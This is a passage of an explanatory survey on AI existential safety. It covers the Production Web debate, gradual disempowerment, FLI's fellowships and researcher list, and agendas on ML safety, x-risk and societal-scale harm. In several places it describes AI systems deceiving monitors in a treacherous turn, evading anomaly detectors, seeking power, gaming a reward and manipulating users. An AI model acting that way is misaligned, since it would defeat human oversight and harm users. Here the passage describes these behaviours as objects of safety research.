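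The best case against relying on intent alignment came from a commenter's revised version of the flash war, in which leaders hand military decisions to systems that are honest and loyal but bad at military bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend commitments to immediate retaliation, a crisis triggers those commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would give such complete and irreversible control to systems that could not forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might trust a system because it had done well in other fields. Everyone dies in this scenario even though no system has bad intentions, but the cause is a failure of competence, so systems that forecast better might prevent it.

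They also disagreed about who would solve alignment. Critch expected companies to do much of this work, so he thought an extra researcher could do more good by studying cooperation. Christiano replied that a misaligned system may please the board and pass every audit, so customers will often be satisfied before the system is safe. He also thought that the companies in the story, which adopt less reliably aligned systems, contradicted Critch's earlier claim that reliability largely decides when companies deploy a product. Critch explained that he meant reliable enough to give each owner a competitive advantage, which could be far below what human survival requires. That answer removes the inconsistency, but it also gives Christiano a reason to say that alignment needs more work than companies will do unprompted.

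Shah, summarising the post for his newsletter, wrote that the Production Web combines a failure of alignment with a failure of coordination, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people made either failure much less severe. Critch agreed, which means that the story is not an example of extinction after people have solved alignment. It does support Critch's advice that some researchers should work on cooperation. Christiano did not generally object to that advice, but he expected more from improving coordination among existing people and institutions than from the multi-agent training and social choice research that Critch favoured.

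### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and others, develops the argument without assuming that companies defend themselves against their owners. It holds that incremental AI development could lead to existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society, even without hostile AI or any single transformative advance.

The central idea is that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, people earn a smaller share of total income, and their spending has less effect on what companies produce. Culture has always depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss more of what people see, ideas can spread without being good for the people who hold them. The state needs taxpayers,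 soldiers and officials. A government that taxes automated companies and uses AI for administration and policing has less reason to fear a strike or listen to voters.

Losses in one of these areas can cause losses in the others. Companies with more economic power can influence laws and public opinion, so people who have lost their jobs may find it harder to protect themselves through politics.

This partly answers Shulman, who relied on governments to protect their citizens. It also weakens Christiano's appeal to shareholders, since an aligned company may serve its owners well and do nothing for people who own no shares. An honest AI assistant could tell an unemployed woman how she was losing influence, but the warning would not give her bargaining power. The same assistant could help people organise while they still have votes, jobs and property, so much depends on whether they recognise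 the problem before they lose these.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider a broader outcome than Critch's stories do. People who had permanently lost their influence might still be alive and comfortable. That could count as an existential catastrophe under the definition in Critch's 2020 essay, but not under the extinction-only definition in ARCHES. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would lead to extinction must also explain why powerful institutions would let people die when, as Christiano argued, keeping them alive would take very few resources.

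*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one possible route as a flowchart. More capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces people from economically viable jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of its management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. The flowchart makes the causal claim easier to examine but does not test it. For example, a government could usually pay benefits to unemployed people before they starved, so the route is fatal only if the state fails as well.

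*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues and another by Kasirzadeh. According to the paper, accounts of this kind assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because if millions of people lost their wages, companies would lose customers and governments would face unrest, and either could slow investment in AI. A defender could answer that automated companies can sell to one another, as they do in the Production Web, and that rival countries would be afraid to slow down. Neither answer is certain to hold early on, when companies still depend heavily on human customers.

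### Which evidence would decide between them

Christiano's argument succeeds against the Production Web as Critch wrote it, because the scenario's last two steps do not follow if each system keeps trying to do what its owner wants, including when she wants it to stop. But the argument does not show that alignment is enough for survival. Survival also depends on the warnings being accurate and arriving in time, and on the people who receive them being willing and able to act.

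Critch's argument establishes that aligning each system does not logically guarantee that humanity survives, which is enough to justify separate terms. But it does not show that most of the danger would remain after people had solved alignment, and his claim that alignment research is generally unhelpful to existential safety depends on something close to that.

Researchers could test some of the remaining questions empirically. They could compare companies that keep human review of automated decisions with similar companies that drop it. If review reduces growth by a few per cent, Christiano's calculation suggests that careful companies can survive for a very long time. If it halves growth, boards will face the pressure that Critch described. Researchers could also give AI systems loyal to different users a shared resource to manage, and see whether the systems reach agreements that protect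 it. If they do, that would support Christiano's hope that aligned systems can do much of the bargaining themselves.

Testing whether institutions would hold up is harder. *System Level Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes having groups of AI agents mount coordinated attacks on institutions, then checking whether societies still form accurate beliefs and institutions still reward truth-seeking. Failures would count against Shulman's confidence that governments will understand the danger in time, but passing would be less conclusive because gradual disempowerment can happen without an attacker. To test for gradual disempowerment, researchers would have to track real countries as AI replaces workers and see whether governments that depend less on taxing wages are also less attentive to their citizens.

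## The Future of Life Institute's fellowships and list of researchers

In autumn 2021, a few months after Critch and Christiano argued about the Production Web, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began offering money for research on "AI existential safety". Applicants needed to know what research would qualify, so FLI had to turn the term into a criterion for awarding grants.

### Three names for FLI's grants

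FLI had already run two rounds of AI grants under other names:

| Year | Name | Money | Recipients | What the work had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI safety | About $7 million in the first awards | 37 teams | Make AI more robust or beneficial |
| 2018 | AGI safety | $2 million | 10 projects | The same, with a bearing on artificial general intelligence |
| 2021 | AI existential safety | Part of a $25 million programme | 9 fellows in the first class | Help to understand or prevent an existential catastrophe |

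In 2015, "AI safety" had its broad meaning. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) described the aim of the program, which Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded, as "keeping AI robust and beneficial". The call for proposals, quoted in *Communications of the ACM*, excluded work on "the standard goal of making AI more capable". It did not require research to address harm of any particular scale, so research on car crashes could qualify.

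The Future of Life Institute (FLI) narrowed the subject of its second round of grants. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explains that many groups and funders had entered the field since 2015, but a lot of them worked on immediate or short-term problems. Few resources went to the problems that would matter if researchers built machines able to outperform people at every cognitive task. Each proposal therefore had to deal with such machines directly or explain why the work was a necessary step towards making them safe. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced the ten winners.

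Several of these winners were already working on the problems that ARCHES would raise two years later, and they did not need the term "existential safety" to get funding. Abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describe a game-theoretic model of a race to build powerful AI, a method for learning what several interacting agents want, and a study of how states could verify agreements about AI. Another abstract describes the control of a superintelligent agent as possibly the century's "most significant existential risk".

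The third name appeared during 2021. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced a $25 million programme to reduce existential risks of all kinds, funded by the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the community around the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. The Future of Life Institute's longer announcement mentioned a postdoctoral fellowship "for AI Safety", which was tentatively due to open for applications in September. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) invited applications for the fellowships, which were now "in AI Existential Safety".

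FLI does not seem to have explained the change of name. Its president, Max Tegmark, came closest in an FLI podcast about the programme. He said that nobody much minds if a faulty robot vacuum cleaner falls down the stairs, and that the new grants were for the safety of systems so powerful that they could end human existence. Daniel Filan, who led the fellowship programme, said in the same podcast that people might know which professors were interested in safety in general, but that it was less clear which of them wanted to supervise work on existential safety. These remarks explain why FLI wanted a narrower subject than "AI safety", a term Critch also found too broad, but not why it preferred "existential safety" to "AGI safety", the name it already had.

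The new name quite likely came from Critch. FLI had interviewed him about ARCHES in 2020, and Filan had debated governance demands with him later that year. But this is an inference from those contacts, and neither Tegmark nor Filan credited him in the podcast.

The change also affected which projects could qualify. Research on an AI system that could kill everyone without being generally intelligent was outside the scope of the 2018 competition unless the applicant could connect it to AGI, but it is within the scope of the 2021 fellowships. An applicant who wanted to spread the economic benefits of AGI more fairly had a good case in 2018 but would find it harder to qualify now.

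FLI did not use the new name consistently. In the podcast, Tegmark also spoke of a "well-paid postdoc in AI safety", and Jones (2022) introduced the first fellows in the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* as winners of "AI safety research grants".

### What counts as AI existential safety research

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* has two branches:

1. **Analysis.** This is research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and on which kinds of research could minimise the risk. For example, a researcher might set out a group of technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or argue that an existing group of problems is misguided. She might also specify properties that make an AI system more or less dangerous and find ways to measure them.
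2. **Technical solutions.** This is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help humanity reduce the existential risk from "highly impactful AI technology" to extremely low levels. FLI's examples are interpretability and verification, objectives that do not encourage a system to deceive its overseers or amass resources, mathematical tools for analysing advanced systems, and protection of those systems against cyberattack. Solving the problems that analysts have identified also counts, as does building benchmarks for them.

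ARCHES would qualify as analysis, since it sets out technical problems and argues that work on them could reduce the risk of extinction. Critch's November 2020 essay would also qualify, since he argued in it that some popular research areas did little for existential safety. FLI was therefore willing to fund criticism of the field's priorities as well as work that followed them.

"Extremely low levels" is a high standard, but research under the branch for technical solutions only has to be capable of assisting humanity to get there, and almost any useful finding about AI could do that. FLI narrows the subject mainly through the qualifications it attaches to its examples. Interpretability, for instance, counts only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in situations it has not encountered before.

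FLI's definition covers more outcomes than the one in ARCHES. It describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", almost exactly Bostrom's wording from 2002. Extinction is only one example, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship under which everyone survived would meet FLI's definition but not the one in ARCHES. This makes students who worry about lasting disempowerment eligible, but reviewers have to decide which losses of potential are drastic enough. Critch and Krueger had chosen extinction to avoid that argument. ARCHES also excludes dangerous technologies that AI helps people invent, while FLI does not, so a student who wanted to stop AI systems from helping someone design a lethal virus could reasonably apply.

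FLI's definition is less specific than ARCHES about the number of people and systems involved. It does not mention stakeholders, delegation or interactions between systems. Its examples refer to AI systems, their human overseers and humanity as a whole, and most of them would fit in an agenda on alignment in the narrow sense. A student could still propose work on systems with several owners by citing ARCHES, because the definition includes solving problems that analysts have identified as important. But anyone can publish an argument that a favourite problem matters for human survival, so that clause would admit a great deal, and reviewers have to judge how good the argument is.

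Research on institutions fits FLI's 2021 definition less well. FLI had expected to spend very roughly 30% of the 2018 money on economics, law, ethics, policy and similar subjects. Under the 2021 definition, a lawyer's analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe could qualify, but a proposed treaty to prevent one would not, because it isn't "technical research". FLI now has a separate PhD fellowship in US–China AI governance, without "existential safety" in its title. This division could leave out problems like the one in Critch's medical-bill example, where fatal mistakes happen between institutions that each do their own job.

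### The rule about a coherent plan

FLI names two kinds of research that do not automatically count as AI existential safety. One is work to prevent smaller harms, such as car crashes or racial bias in programs that predict reoffending. The other is work that makes AI more competent in general. Either can count if it is part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it to minimise existential risk.

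Suppose three students apply. The first has an interpretability method that shows which parts of an X-ray led a program to diagnose cancer. Interpretability is among FLI's examples, but explaining a diagnosis would not be enough to qualify. The student would have a good case if they planned to use the method to find out whether a system that behaves well under supervision would deceive its overseers when unsupervised.

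The second student wants to audit a program that predicts reoffending for racial bias. FLI lists almost exactly this project as an example of work that does not qualify by itself. But the student might have chosen the program because court records let her check her results, and might intend to develop a general test for objectives that a system's developers have not disclosed. If she also explained how she would try the test on more powerful systems, the audit could qualify. Critch argued less directly for fairness research, based on its value for governance. That argument probably would not satisfy FLI, because the audit itself would not generalise to existential risks.

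The third student wants to build a better generative model, which FLI also uses as an example of work that does not automatically count. He might argue that a better model could simulate rare emergencies in which to test dangerous systems. This plan may be coherent, but companies could also use his model to build more powerful systems sooner. FLI's definition does not require applicants to weigh such side effects, though a careful reviewer would presumably raise them. ARCHES discusses them for each of its research directions.

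In 2015 and 2018, FLI ruled out research focused on making AI more capable. Since 2021, it has been more lenient towards such research if it comes with a plan, but stricter about the size of the harm.

Under a rule about plans, two students could run the same experiment and only the one who wrote a better account of its purpose would qualify. FLI addressed a similar problem in its 2018 competition, when it warned applicants against "fishing for money", meaning recasting an existing research programme to fit the call, and said that it would not fund such proposals. The main protection against this is now the word "coherent", which FLI does not define.

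The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* has a sentence about work on smaller harms that the stand-alone version lacks. It says, "We believe this kind of work is valuable", and explains that such work is simply outside the fellowship's scope. This should ease Critch's worry about pushing away potential allies.

### The fellowships

Tegmark said that the grants were meant to bring talented people into the field, not to answer all the technical questions. He said that professors who wanted to work on AI safety could already get money from other funders, but that there were almost no such professors. FLI therefore started with people who might become professors.

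The PhD fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. FLI also refunds shortlisted applicants the cost of applying to up to five PhD programmes. The postdoctoral fellowship pays $80,000 a year. It lasts three years, subject to a satisfactory progress report each year, according to ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. Both fellowships include $10,000 for research expenses, and FLI adjusts the stipends for other countries. The stipends are the same as in 2021, so inflation has reduced what they can buy.

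Fellowship applicants can come from anywhere and study anywhere. A postdoctoral applicant must find a mentor at the host institution who promises in writing to support the applicant's existential safety research, according to Harvard University's notice for applicants, *Future of Life Institute*. In the first round, an outside panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications.

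FLI's lists of winners in October 2026 gave the following classes:

| Class | PhD fellows | Their universities | Postdoctoral fellows | Their universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | Berkeley (4), Cambridge, ETH Zurich, MIT, Toronto | 1 | Berkeley |
| 2023 | 2 | Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon | 1 | MIT |
| 2024 | 2 | Oxford, Stanford | 2 | Oxford, one not given |
| 2025 | 2 | Berkeley, Stanford | 0 | – |
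| 2026 | 3 | Oxford (2), Washington | 0 | – |
| Total | 17 | | 4 | |

The Future of Life Institute changes its lists over time. In August 2026, it listed Yawen Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, and by October it had moved Duan to the class of 2026 at Oxford. Toronto appears in the table because Zhijing Jin, a fellow from 2022, is now an assistant professor there.

Despite the open eligibility rules, every university on the lists is in the United States, Canada, Britain or Switzerland, and six of the 17 PhD fellows are at Berkeley. In an online appraisal of FLI's work, a researcher who helped to review PhD applications wrote that most of the ones they read were outstanding, but that they came mostly from a handful of universities. The reviewer concluded that FLI could probably expand the programme without lowering its standards.

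The fellowships did not expand afterwards, at least on FLI's lists, where no later class is close to the size of the first. A lack of money is probably not the whole reason. Stipends for all 17 PhD fellows would cost $3.4 million over five years, before tuition and expenses, and Filan had said in 2021 that he did not expect to run out of money for really good applicants. Some winners may have declined, or other reviewers may have been stricter. The appraisal is not conclusive, because it comes from one grateful reviewer who saw only some of the applications.

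FLI runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, but does not say how the two organisations divide the work. The latest round closed on 21 November 2025 for PhD students and on 5 January 2026 for postdoctoral researchers. FLI is not accepting applications in autumn 2026. It says it is pausing to reassess the programme's direction, and has not said when applications will reopen.

Fellows must also agree to donate half of their gross pay each month, including stock options and bonuses, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The money goes to a charity acceptable to both sides. The condition covers companies that are racing to build AGI or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation, and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. FLI believes that a fellow who takes a job at such a company, even on a safety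 team, does humanity net harm.

This condition is stricter than the definition. Someone on OpenAI's safety team who studies whether models deceive their overseers is doing AI existential safety research by FLI's own criteria, yet FLI thinks a fellow who moved there would do more harm than good. The pledge therefore reflects FLI's opinion about who should employ such researchers, and a person could accept the definition but reject the pledge. FLI says the condition is meant to keep the research community free of financial conflicts of interest. In the 2021 podcast, however, Tegmark hoped that fellows would become professors or work in companies and train others there.

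### What the fellows call their work

FLI lists 15 papers as results of its PhD fellowship. None has "existential" in its title. One title contains "safety" and another contains "alignment".

Stephen Casper, from the class of 2022, is listed with *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, a 2023 paper on red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Casper also worked with two classmates, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, on *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which is about the weaknesses of a standard way of training AI systems on people's judgements. Duan's entry is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), so a paper about alignment counts as a result of a fellowship in existential safety.

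The other 11 papers, listed under "AI Safety Papers", come from Jin's group. Their topics range from content moderation in different countries to whether language models support limits on human rights. One, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), examines whether a society of language-model agents can sustain cooperation. This question is close to the multi/multi problem in ARCHES, which the fellowship's definition does not mention.

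The same people do use FLI's label when they write about the fellowship. In an online notice for the 2023 round, Chen and Jin called it a fellowship "to study AI existential safety", repeated FLI's definition and recommended that others apply. They seem to use "AI existential safety" to tell applicants what the money is for, and to choose paper titles that show other researchers what the experiments were about.

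A paper's title is weak evidence of the researcher's motive. A researcher may study jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) because she fears extinction, but leave that out of the title because her reviewers are interested in jailbreaks. FLI also chooses people for up to five years and cannot know in advance what they will publish, so it may never have checked these papers against its definition. The list names papers for only five of the 17 PhD fellows, and for nobody who joined in 2024 or 2025.

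Some fellows have had two labels at once for the same research. Open Philanthropy, which helped to pay for FLI's 2015 round, split the funding equally with FLI for several members of its own 2022 class of "Open Phil AI Fellows".

### The AI Existential Safety Community

FLI opened its list of researchers, which it calls the AI Existential Safety Community, in 2021 together with the fellowships. Filan hoped that students who had just learned that technical work might reduce the risk of extinction would use the list to find a supervisor and then win a fellowship. The list shows faculty members and other AI researchers separately, and both groups apply through FLI.

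Professors have a strong incentive to join. FLI invites applications from those "interested in free funding for grad students or postdocs", and Tegmark said in the podcast that a professor who took on a fellow would get something like a free student or postdoc. Filan said that professors fill in a form about why they are interested, and that FLI features people it thinks would make good supervisors. Other researchers can publicise their work, apply for travel money and receive invitations to workshops. Fellows become members automatically.

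In April 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* listed 34 faculty members and 50 other researchers. By September 2026, it listed 63 faculty members. A more recent version lists 64, adding Fazl Barez of Oxford, who was among the other researchers in 2024.

These figures count entries on a web page, which may differ from the number of members. None of the 2022 or 2023 fellows appeared among the 84 names in April 2024, although all were entitled to automatic membership. All 34 faculty members from 2024 were still listed in September 2026, but the list doesn't show whether they all stayed interested or whether people seldom ask FLI to remove their names.

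The reviewer who appraised the fellowships thought the community was useful. Before it existed, the only lists of such researchers were a few spreadsheets that were hard to find and did not make clear whether the people on them wanted to be known for this work. The new list made the field look more respectable to academics and helped people who lived far from the field's main centres. The reviewer had met Victor Veitch, a professor at the University of Chicago, through FLI and applied with him for postdoctoral grants, which is good evidence that the list can introduce people to one another. The reviewer described the members as interested in "AI Safety and Alignment", a small sign that the name "AI existential safety" mattered little.

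### What a listing shows

A listing shows that a researcher was willing to appear publicly under the heading "AI existential safety". This is informative because the subject's association with science fiction had put some academics off. A professor's listing also suggests some willingness to supervise a student in the area.

Being on the list does not show that a researcher thinks extinction is likely, or even that she spends much time on it. The page describes its members as researchers "who want AI to be safe, ethical, and beneficial", including if AI eventually surpasses people at essentially all tasks. Hardly any AI researcher would disagree with that. Being listed also does not show that she would choose the term "AI existential safety" herself, or that she agrees with FLI about regulation or about working for AI companies. Alex Turner, for example, is listed with Google DeepMind as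 his affiliation, which is one of the companies named in the fellows' pledge.

The benefits make a listing weaker evidence of commitment, because they give mildly interested researchers a reason to join too. A professor with only a slight interest in extinction still has good reason to fill in a form that might bring her a student at no cost. FLI's screening should remove some of these people, though it relies heavily on what they write about themselves. One guest post on the community page is about making AI in education safe for children, which also suggests a broad membership.

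This does not mean that members are insincere. Stuart Russell and Krueger are both on the list, and both have written at length about how AI could cause a catastrophe, so their publications are much better evidence of their views than their listings are. If a member has no such publications, the listing is a reason to ask what she thinks but does not establish it. Absence from the list is even weaker evidence of a researcher's views. In April 2024 the list included Krueger but not Critch, who had argued for the term at greater length than anyone else.

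## Research agendas that addressed the same risks under other names

Some researchers who worried about extinction from AI used terms other than "existential safety" in their research agendas. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) used "ML safety", where ML stands for machine learning. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) used "x-risk". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) used "societal-scale risks", although Critch had been the main advocate of "existential safety".

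| Agenda | Outcomes that count | Problems between many systems | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHES | Human extinction | Central | AI researchers |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Harm of any size, with emphasis on rare and long-term risks | Marginal | Machine-learning researchers in general |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | Included, mainly as competition between organisations | Safety researchers, including newcomers to x-risk |
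| Critch and Russell | Harm to a whole society, up to extinction | Central | Not stated, but they discuss both research and regulation |

### ML safety

Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student at Berkeley, wrote *Unsolved Problems* with colleagues from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. They define ML safety as machine-learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is one that comes from rare, extreme events. They divide the subject into four areas:

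- **Robustness** means coping with unusual events and with attackers. A self-driving car, for example, should ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
- **Monitoring** means detecting misuse and hidden behaviour. Someone might have tampered with a face-recognition system so that it admits anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery.
- **Alignment** means giving systems objectives that reflect human values, and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. In one boat-racing game, an AI system scored highly by going the wrong way, hitting other boats and catching fire.
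- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning to reduce dangers in the surroundings of AI systems, for instance by defending computers against attack or helping leaders to judge a crisis.

The main text of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues does not mention human extinction, even when it cites ARCHES, which it describes as a commentary on safety research that discusses multiple stakeholders. The appendix, however, rates the importance of 12 research problems from one to three. A one means that progress on the problem would reduce the risk of catastrophes, a two that it would directly reduce the risk of "potential permanent catastrophes", and a three that those permanent catastrophes are among the more plausible ones. No problem gets a one, and five get a three.

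In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, Hendrycks wrote that the paper was meant to make the case for safety to the broader machine-learning community. In an accompanying comment, he wrote that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and had kept existential risks implicit or called them "permanent catastrophe" to "prevent needless dismissiveness".

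He thought the problems needed thousands of researchers, and wanted more than a third of the machine-learning community to work on them. He believed that research exclusively about AGI would not attract enough people in time, and that researchers who would not deal with existing risks would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. He therefore planned to win researchers over with interesting problems and professional prestige rather than philosophical arguments about alignment.

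Hendrycks and a co-author repeated the point in a later series of posts, Pragmatic AI Safety, writing that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They offered no survey to support this, but it fits Critch's rough guess about researchers at NeurIPS, by which a large majority might not acknowledge the risk.

Hendrycks could describe the same research to two audiences:

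| Research problem | Reason in *Unsolved Problems* | Reason for readers concerned about x-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | Warn operators about hazards and new kinds of misuse | Spot engineered microbes, deceptive AI systems and inventions that could destroy civilisation |
| Making models honest | Show human monitors what a model believes | Prevent a "treacherous turn", in which a system hides its plans until people can no longer stop it |
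| Clarifying values | Correct a system's objectives as people's ethical views develop | Avoid making bad values permanent |
| Improving cybersecurity | Protect AI systems and infrastructure from attack | Keep powerful models from spreading, which may be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

This approach lets a researcher contribute without accepting any argument about extinction, but it also withholds information she might need to choose a useful project. An anomaly detector that catches intruders on a company network may be useless against an AI system that knows about the detector and is trying to evade it. If she doesn't know that Hendrycks is worried about the evasive AI system, she may spend years on network intruders. ARCHES had warned that avoiding the subject of extinction could impair discussion of it. *Unsolved Problems* makes such a mistake less likely by describing models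 that might learn to deceive their monitors, though it does not say that humanity's survival could depend on catching them.

### One system or many

*Unsolved Problems* (Hendrycks and colleagues) and ARCHES (Critch and Krueger) both discuss the flash crash of 2010 but draw different lessons from it. ARCHES uses it to show that algorithms with different owners can interact disastrously. *Unsolved Problems* uses it as an example of poor robustness, because trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and created a feedback loop. It suggests testing systems in simulated environments that contain such loops. Such tests would help, but a program that behaves well in its own test could still contribute to a crash when thousands of other programs are trading.

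They do recognise a version of the problem that Critch had described in his Production Web earlier that year. They argue that even if companies paid for all the harm they cause, the economy as a whole would still roughly maximise material wealth, which is not the same as human wellbeing. Extreme automation could widen the gap between the two. But their research directions mostly concern the design and use of individual systems. They say only that using machine learning to help people cooperate "may emerge as a research area".

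The Pragmatic AI Safety post by Hendrycks and his co-author presents having many AI systems as a form of protection. If one system had the power to destroy humanity, a single failure could be enough, but if several systems shared that power, their failures might be independent. For example, if extinction required three systems to fail, and each independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of extinction would be 0.1³, or 0.1%.

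The calculation assumes that the systems are independent. The flash crash is a good reason to doubt this, since the trading programs reacted to one another. Three copies of the same model would also share the same faults. Dividing power among systems therefore protects people much better against one rogue system than against the kind of collective failure that worried Critch.

### Naming x-risk openly

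In *Unsolved Problems*, Hendrycks had left existential risk implicit for a general machine-learning audience. Nine months later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, again with Hendrycks as first author, named existential risk in its title. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that much AI safety research aims to reduce x-risk, but that the literature lacked a grounded discussion of the risk itself. They wrote the paper as a guide for safety researchers, with background material for people new to x-risk.

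They named the risk of existential catastrophe openly without claiming that it was high. They called it primarily future-oriented, and noted that many people thought it improbable and that some estimates put its probability over the next century in the single-digit percentages.

Their definition of existential risk is close to Bostrom's and wider than the one in ARCHES. They describe eight speculative hazards:

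- **Weaponisation:** people use AI to cause destruction.
- **Enfeeblement:** people hand over so much work that they can no longer govern themselves.
- **Eroded epistemics:** misinformation and manipulation make people less rational.
- **Proxy misspecification:** a system pursues a measurable goal that leaves out what people value.
- **Value lock-in:** one group's values, or a bad state of affairs, become permanent.
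- **Emergent functionality:** a system develops abilities or goals that its designers did not expect.
- **Deception:** a system misleads people because this helps it achieve its goals.
- **Power-seeking:** a system acquires power for the same reason.

Enfeeblement, one of the risks Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, also appears in ARCHES. They mention the use of drug-discovery software to find chemical weapons as a case of weaponisation, which resembles the dangerous inventions that Critch and Krueger had excluded. Value lock-in can count as an existential risk in Hendrycks and Mazeika's account even if everyone survives. It also covers groups stuck in a bad equilibrium that resists attempts to escape it, much like Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes.

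Once they had named the risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika could also say how it differs from ordinary danger. They measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. For most products, people accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is always worth adding another nine.

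If humanity has a constant 99% chance of surviving each year, it can expect to last about 100 years. At 99.9%, one nine more, that rises to about 1,000 years. Critch's example of a million handoffs, any of which could be fatal, leads to a similar conclusion. He called for 99.99994% reliability, which is a little over six nines. Both calculations assume that the risk is the same in every trial, which is unlikely while the technology and the precautions are changing.

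Hendrycks and Mazeika also share Critch's concern that safety research can speed up the development of dangerous systems. They recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. For example, someone who improves an image classifier's ability to detect anomalies should check whether the improvement came only from making it better at classifying images. This test is practical, but it would miss a method that makes a company confident enough to release a system sooner without changing the system's abilities.

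### Critch and Russell's classification by accountability

Critch and Russell distinguish harm to individual people from "societal-scale" harm, which affects an entire society. Harm to individuals also counts as societal-scale if it is widespread enough, but they do not say how widespread it must be. Extinction is therefore the extreme case in a much larger category.

Their method resembles fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. They start with a societal-scale harm and ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The answers lead to one of six types:

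| Type | What puts a harm in this type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology | Many firms' trading programs together cause a crash |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major impact | Over half of people in their twenties use the same advice chatbot, and groups of friends quit their jobs |
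| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another |
| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm | A company profits from software that creates problems only its own products can solve |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | The creators intended harm and were not working for a state | Someone makes delivery drones carry explosives |
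| 6. State weaponisation | The creators intended harm and were working for a state | A government uses armed drones for mass killing |

Critch and Russell point out that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose to sort by accountability because it suggests where to look for risks and which policies might work. For example, a company that did not foresee a danger needs better forecasting, while one that foresaw it and carried on needs outside pressure.

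The first three types correspond closely to uncoordinated development, unrecognised prepotence and unrecognised misalignment in ARCHES. The last three divide up what ARCHES called voluntary deployment. But involuntary deployment no longer has its own category, so the scheme covers every case only after someone has decided whose intentions matter. Suppose a careful laboratory builds a system it knows to be dangerous, and thieves steal it. If the laboratory is the creator, the questions lead to "wilful indifference", which is unfair to a laboratory that tried to prevent the theft. If the thieves count as creators because they adapted the system, the case belongs under criminal weaponisation.

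Critch and Russell's scope is much wider than that of ARCHES, as their example of an email assistant shows. The assistant suggests replies and explains why each one is a good idea. Users accept more suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous, for example by warning that a friend might take offence. The assistant learns from this, and over several years a large part of the population becomes anxious and secretive. Critch and Russell count this as a societal-scale harm, whereas in ARCHES it would matter only if it contributed to extinction.

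Critch and Russell also try to connect smaller harms with the fate of humanity. In another story, employers use an algorithm to predict which applicants will be arrested. People with high scores cannot find work, some of them steal to meet basic needs, and the police use the same scores to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests seem to confirm the predictions. They claim that all of humanity could become disempowered in a similar way, and retell the Production Web story to explain how. This is a large step, because other people still hold the jobs and run the police in the hiring story, while the Production Web requires automated companies that can do without people altogether.

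Critch and Russell's version of the Production Web has a less certain ending than Critch's stories from 2021. People might shut the companies down, which would bring decades of hardship and perhaps famine. They might have to fight the companies, or they might die out before mounting a defence. To prevent this, Critch and Russell propose that institutions monitor the worldwide "algorithmic economy" and assess whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. This is close to asking whether the economy has become prepotent, though they do not use that word.

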